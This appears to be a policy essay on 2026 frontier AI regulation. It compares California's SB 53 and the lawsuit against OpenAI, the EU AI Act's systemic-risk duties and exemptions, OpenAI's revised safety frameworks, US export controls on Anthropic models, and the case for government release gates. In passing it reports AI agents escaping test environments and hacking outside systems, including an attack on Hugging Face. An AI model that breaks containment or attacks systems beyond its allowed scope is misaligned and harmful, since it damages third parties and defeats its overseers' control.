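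California's main action against a frontier developer so far relies on older laws. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and deliberately leaves protections off during experiments and training.

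Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. If Bonta wins, the court could require particular safeguards before further testing, which SB 53 doesn't do. But the order would bind only OpenAI and would come long after the attack.

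If developers can be sued for breaking their safety promises, they have a reason to promise less. SB 53 specifies which subjects a framework must cover but not how strict it must be. A developer can also weaken its framework and rely on the change immediately, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A legal minimum for the most important safeguards would limit this problem, but legislators would have to decide what those safeguards are.

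### The EU's duty to keep risk acceptable

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

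The Act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. Developers can show that they meet their duties under the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary.

The Code's safety and security chapter asks a developer to go through several steps:

1. Identify the model's systemic risks, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
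2. Analyse each risk through model tests and other evidence.
3. Compare the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, allowing a safety margin.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
5. Go ahead with development, release or use only if they are. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

This is a release gate with legal backing, although the developer still defines the tiers and makes the first judgement. The Commission can challenge that judgement, and could argue that OpenAI accepted too much risk even if it followed its framework exactly. This is the important difference from SB 53, under which California's attorney general would have to show that OpenAI broke its framework.

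Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers, according to The Next Web. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer has to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a new model but doesn't need the office's approval to launch it. The Commission will therefore usually act after a release, which is too late to recall any weights that people have already downloaded.

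The Commission's power to act on harm before release is less clear. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this means the law does not cover the companies' testing. Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never planned to release, seems to fit the exemption well.

There are two good arguments on the other side. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into a real company are operating in the real world, even if nobody intended it. Article 55 also covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if all work before release were exempt. But this second argument is strongest for models that the developer later sells, because a model that stays in-house may never come under the Act.

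The Commission may soon have to decide how broadly to read the exemption. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. If the Commission accepts the broad reading, the EU's duty will have little effect on the stage at which those attacks happened.

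### How OpenAI rewrote its policy for the law

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet what it calls "baseline legal requirements". The document is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework OpenAI needs under the EU Code. OpenAI still uses the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

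| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Highest cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, in nearly the same words |
| Effect of reaching that level | No release without sufficient safeguards, and development halts until OpenAI has specified them | No automatic halt; release depends on whether residual risk is acceptable |
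| Manipulation | No longer tracked | Included, mainly through monitoring after release |

A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would count as serious harm under OpenAI's new framework but not under the old one, since the financial figure is now at least a hundred times lower. A model still doesn't reach the top cyber tier any sooner, because the cyber tiers closely follow the old High and Critical thresholds. For the lower figure to make the standard stricter, OpenAI would have to apply it when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and outsiders can't easily see whether it does.

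OpenAI's new framework does contain a release gate. The company states that it won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk". It also promises to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might make that judgement out of date. A regulator could use these records to compare the company's reasoning with what happened later.

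However, some of OpenAI's most specific promises appear only in the older document. For instance, the new framework omits the promise at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which was to have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI broke that promise today, it could argue that SB 53 requires compliance only with the new framework. California could reply that OpenAI describes the two documents as working together, or that its public statements about the older one were misleading. But the attorney general would have a harder case than if the promise were in the new framework.

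OpenAI may have separated the documents because the laws use different definitions and cover different models. Whatever the reason, it can now keep ambitious commitments in one document and put the legal minimum in the other. This is probably better than deleting the ambitious commitments, since employees and critics can still hold the company to them, but it leaves a court with less to enforce.

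### How Washington limited two releases

In May, President Trump withdrew a draft executive order on frontier models hours before the signing ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The version he signed in June set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their strongest models before release. It shortened the review window from 90 days to 30 and added a clause disclaiming any mandate, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

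Another article in Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created a mandatory system anyway, because the administration would have needed to invoke an existing law or get a new one from Congress.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used an existing law to impose export controls that forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, so a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to block everyone. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

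The law professor Alan Rozenshtein says the Commerce Department's letter set no standards and relied on disputed technical facts. The digital-rights group EFF points out that the controls did not cover other models with similar hacking abilities. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of Claude. The security concern may have been genuine, since the restricted models were exceptionally capable. But without published criteria, people outside the government can't easily tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons.

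OpenAI faced similar pressure two weeks later. On 26 June, it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group that the government had vetted. The company objected to making such vetting "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), but considered it the best way to get wider access. In this case, the administration got the limited release it wanted without a formal ban.

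In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made through Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of the CNBC report).

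The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The exemption for models with downloadable weights is odd from a safety perspective, because nobody can reverse those releases. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards.

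That risk is a good reason to call the system licensing, as Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) does. A developer can legally launch without a review, but it has seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the August framework voluntary "in name only".

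Conner also lists open questions about the unpublished framework, including which models it covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The second question matters because AISI has done some of the most useful outside testing of Astra and Mythos. If the framework limited that testing, the public would have less independent evidence about the models, even though the government would have more control over releases.

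### Fines compared with the cost of waiting

In the earlier example of a launch worth $100 million a week, a four-week delay cost the developer $400 million. Under SB 53, the attorney general would need to prove 400 violations to offset the gain from launching early.

| Measure | Maximum cost to the developer | Delay with the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Under 2 hours |
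| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | About 5 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $33 billion in turnover | About $1 billion | 10 weeks |
| Export controls that stop sales for 19 days | About $270 million in lost profit | 19 days |

The $33 billion is roughly Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026. The EU bases its fines on the previous year's turnover, so a company growing this quickly would face a smaller fine than the table suggests. Even with a $1 billion fine, launching four weeks early would still be profitable on average if the chance of being fined were below 40%.

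The power to stop sales puts more pressure on a developer than state fines do. At the illustrative rate, the 19 days that Fable 5 was off the market would cost the developer about 270 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. An order to give up profits, which Bonta is seeking from OpenAI, would also work better than a small fixed fine, because the penalty would grow with what the company gained by taking the risk.

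Small fines can still have some effect. A company about to sell shares doesn't want a court to find that it misled the public about safety, and a lawsuit can force it to hand over internal documents. But these harms depend on publicity and on how investors react, so they give a company a much less reliable reason to delay a launch than a rule against launching would.

### Should governments have the power to block a launch?

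The main argument for a legal release gate is that it would bind every developer, so none would have to hold back alone or risk an antitrust claim by agreeing with competitors to wait. It would also give someone who doesn't earn money from the model a say in whether its risk was acceptable.

The best argument against binding government gates is the experience of 2026. A government that can block a launch has great leverage over a company that needs the revenue. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warns that an administration could use that leverage to extract concessions and restrict speech. Cyber defenders can also lose a useful tool. In an open letter that EFF cites, cybersecurity experts and executives complained that the controls on Anthropic kept security teams from using the best models to find and fix flaws.

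Officials may also know too little to make good decisions. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that a lack of preparation and expert hiring had led to an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". RANE warns that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. That is a serious objection to long or unpredictable holds, but a weaker one to a few weeks of testing, because Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily accepted delays of that length.

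Most of these objections are weaker against a gate with published rules. A law could state which abilities trigger a review, give officials a deadline, require written reasons and allow a quick court appeal. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of model weights should also include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

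Published rules would not settle how much risk is too much, so a regulator would have to make the same uncertain judgement that OpenAI's leaders made about Astra. The regulator would have less to gain than the developer from approving a launch, but officials who expect blame for disasters and no credit for useful products might block too many launches. Letting developers launch after a deadline unless the regulator objects would reduce that danger, provided the regulator had enough skilled staff to finish its tests in time.

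With those protections, a power to block launches seems better than both the small state fines and the improvised controls of June. That power should also cover dangerous internal use, because a law that applied only at launch would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.
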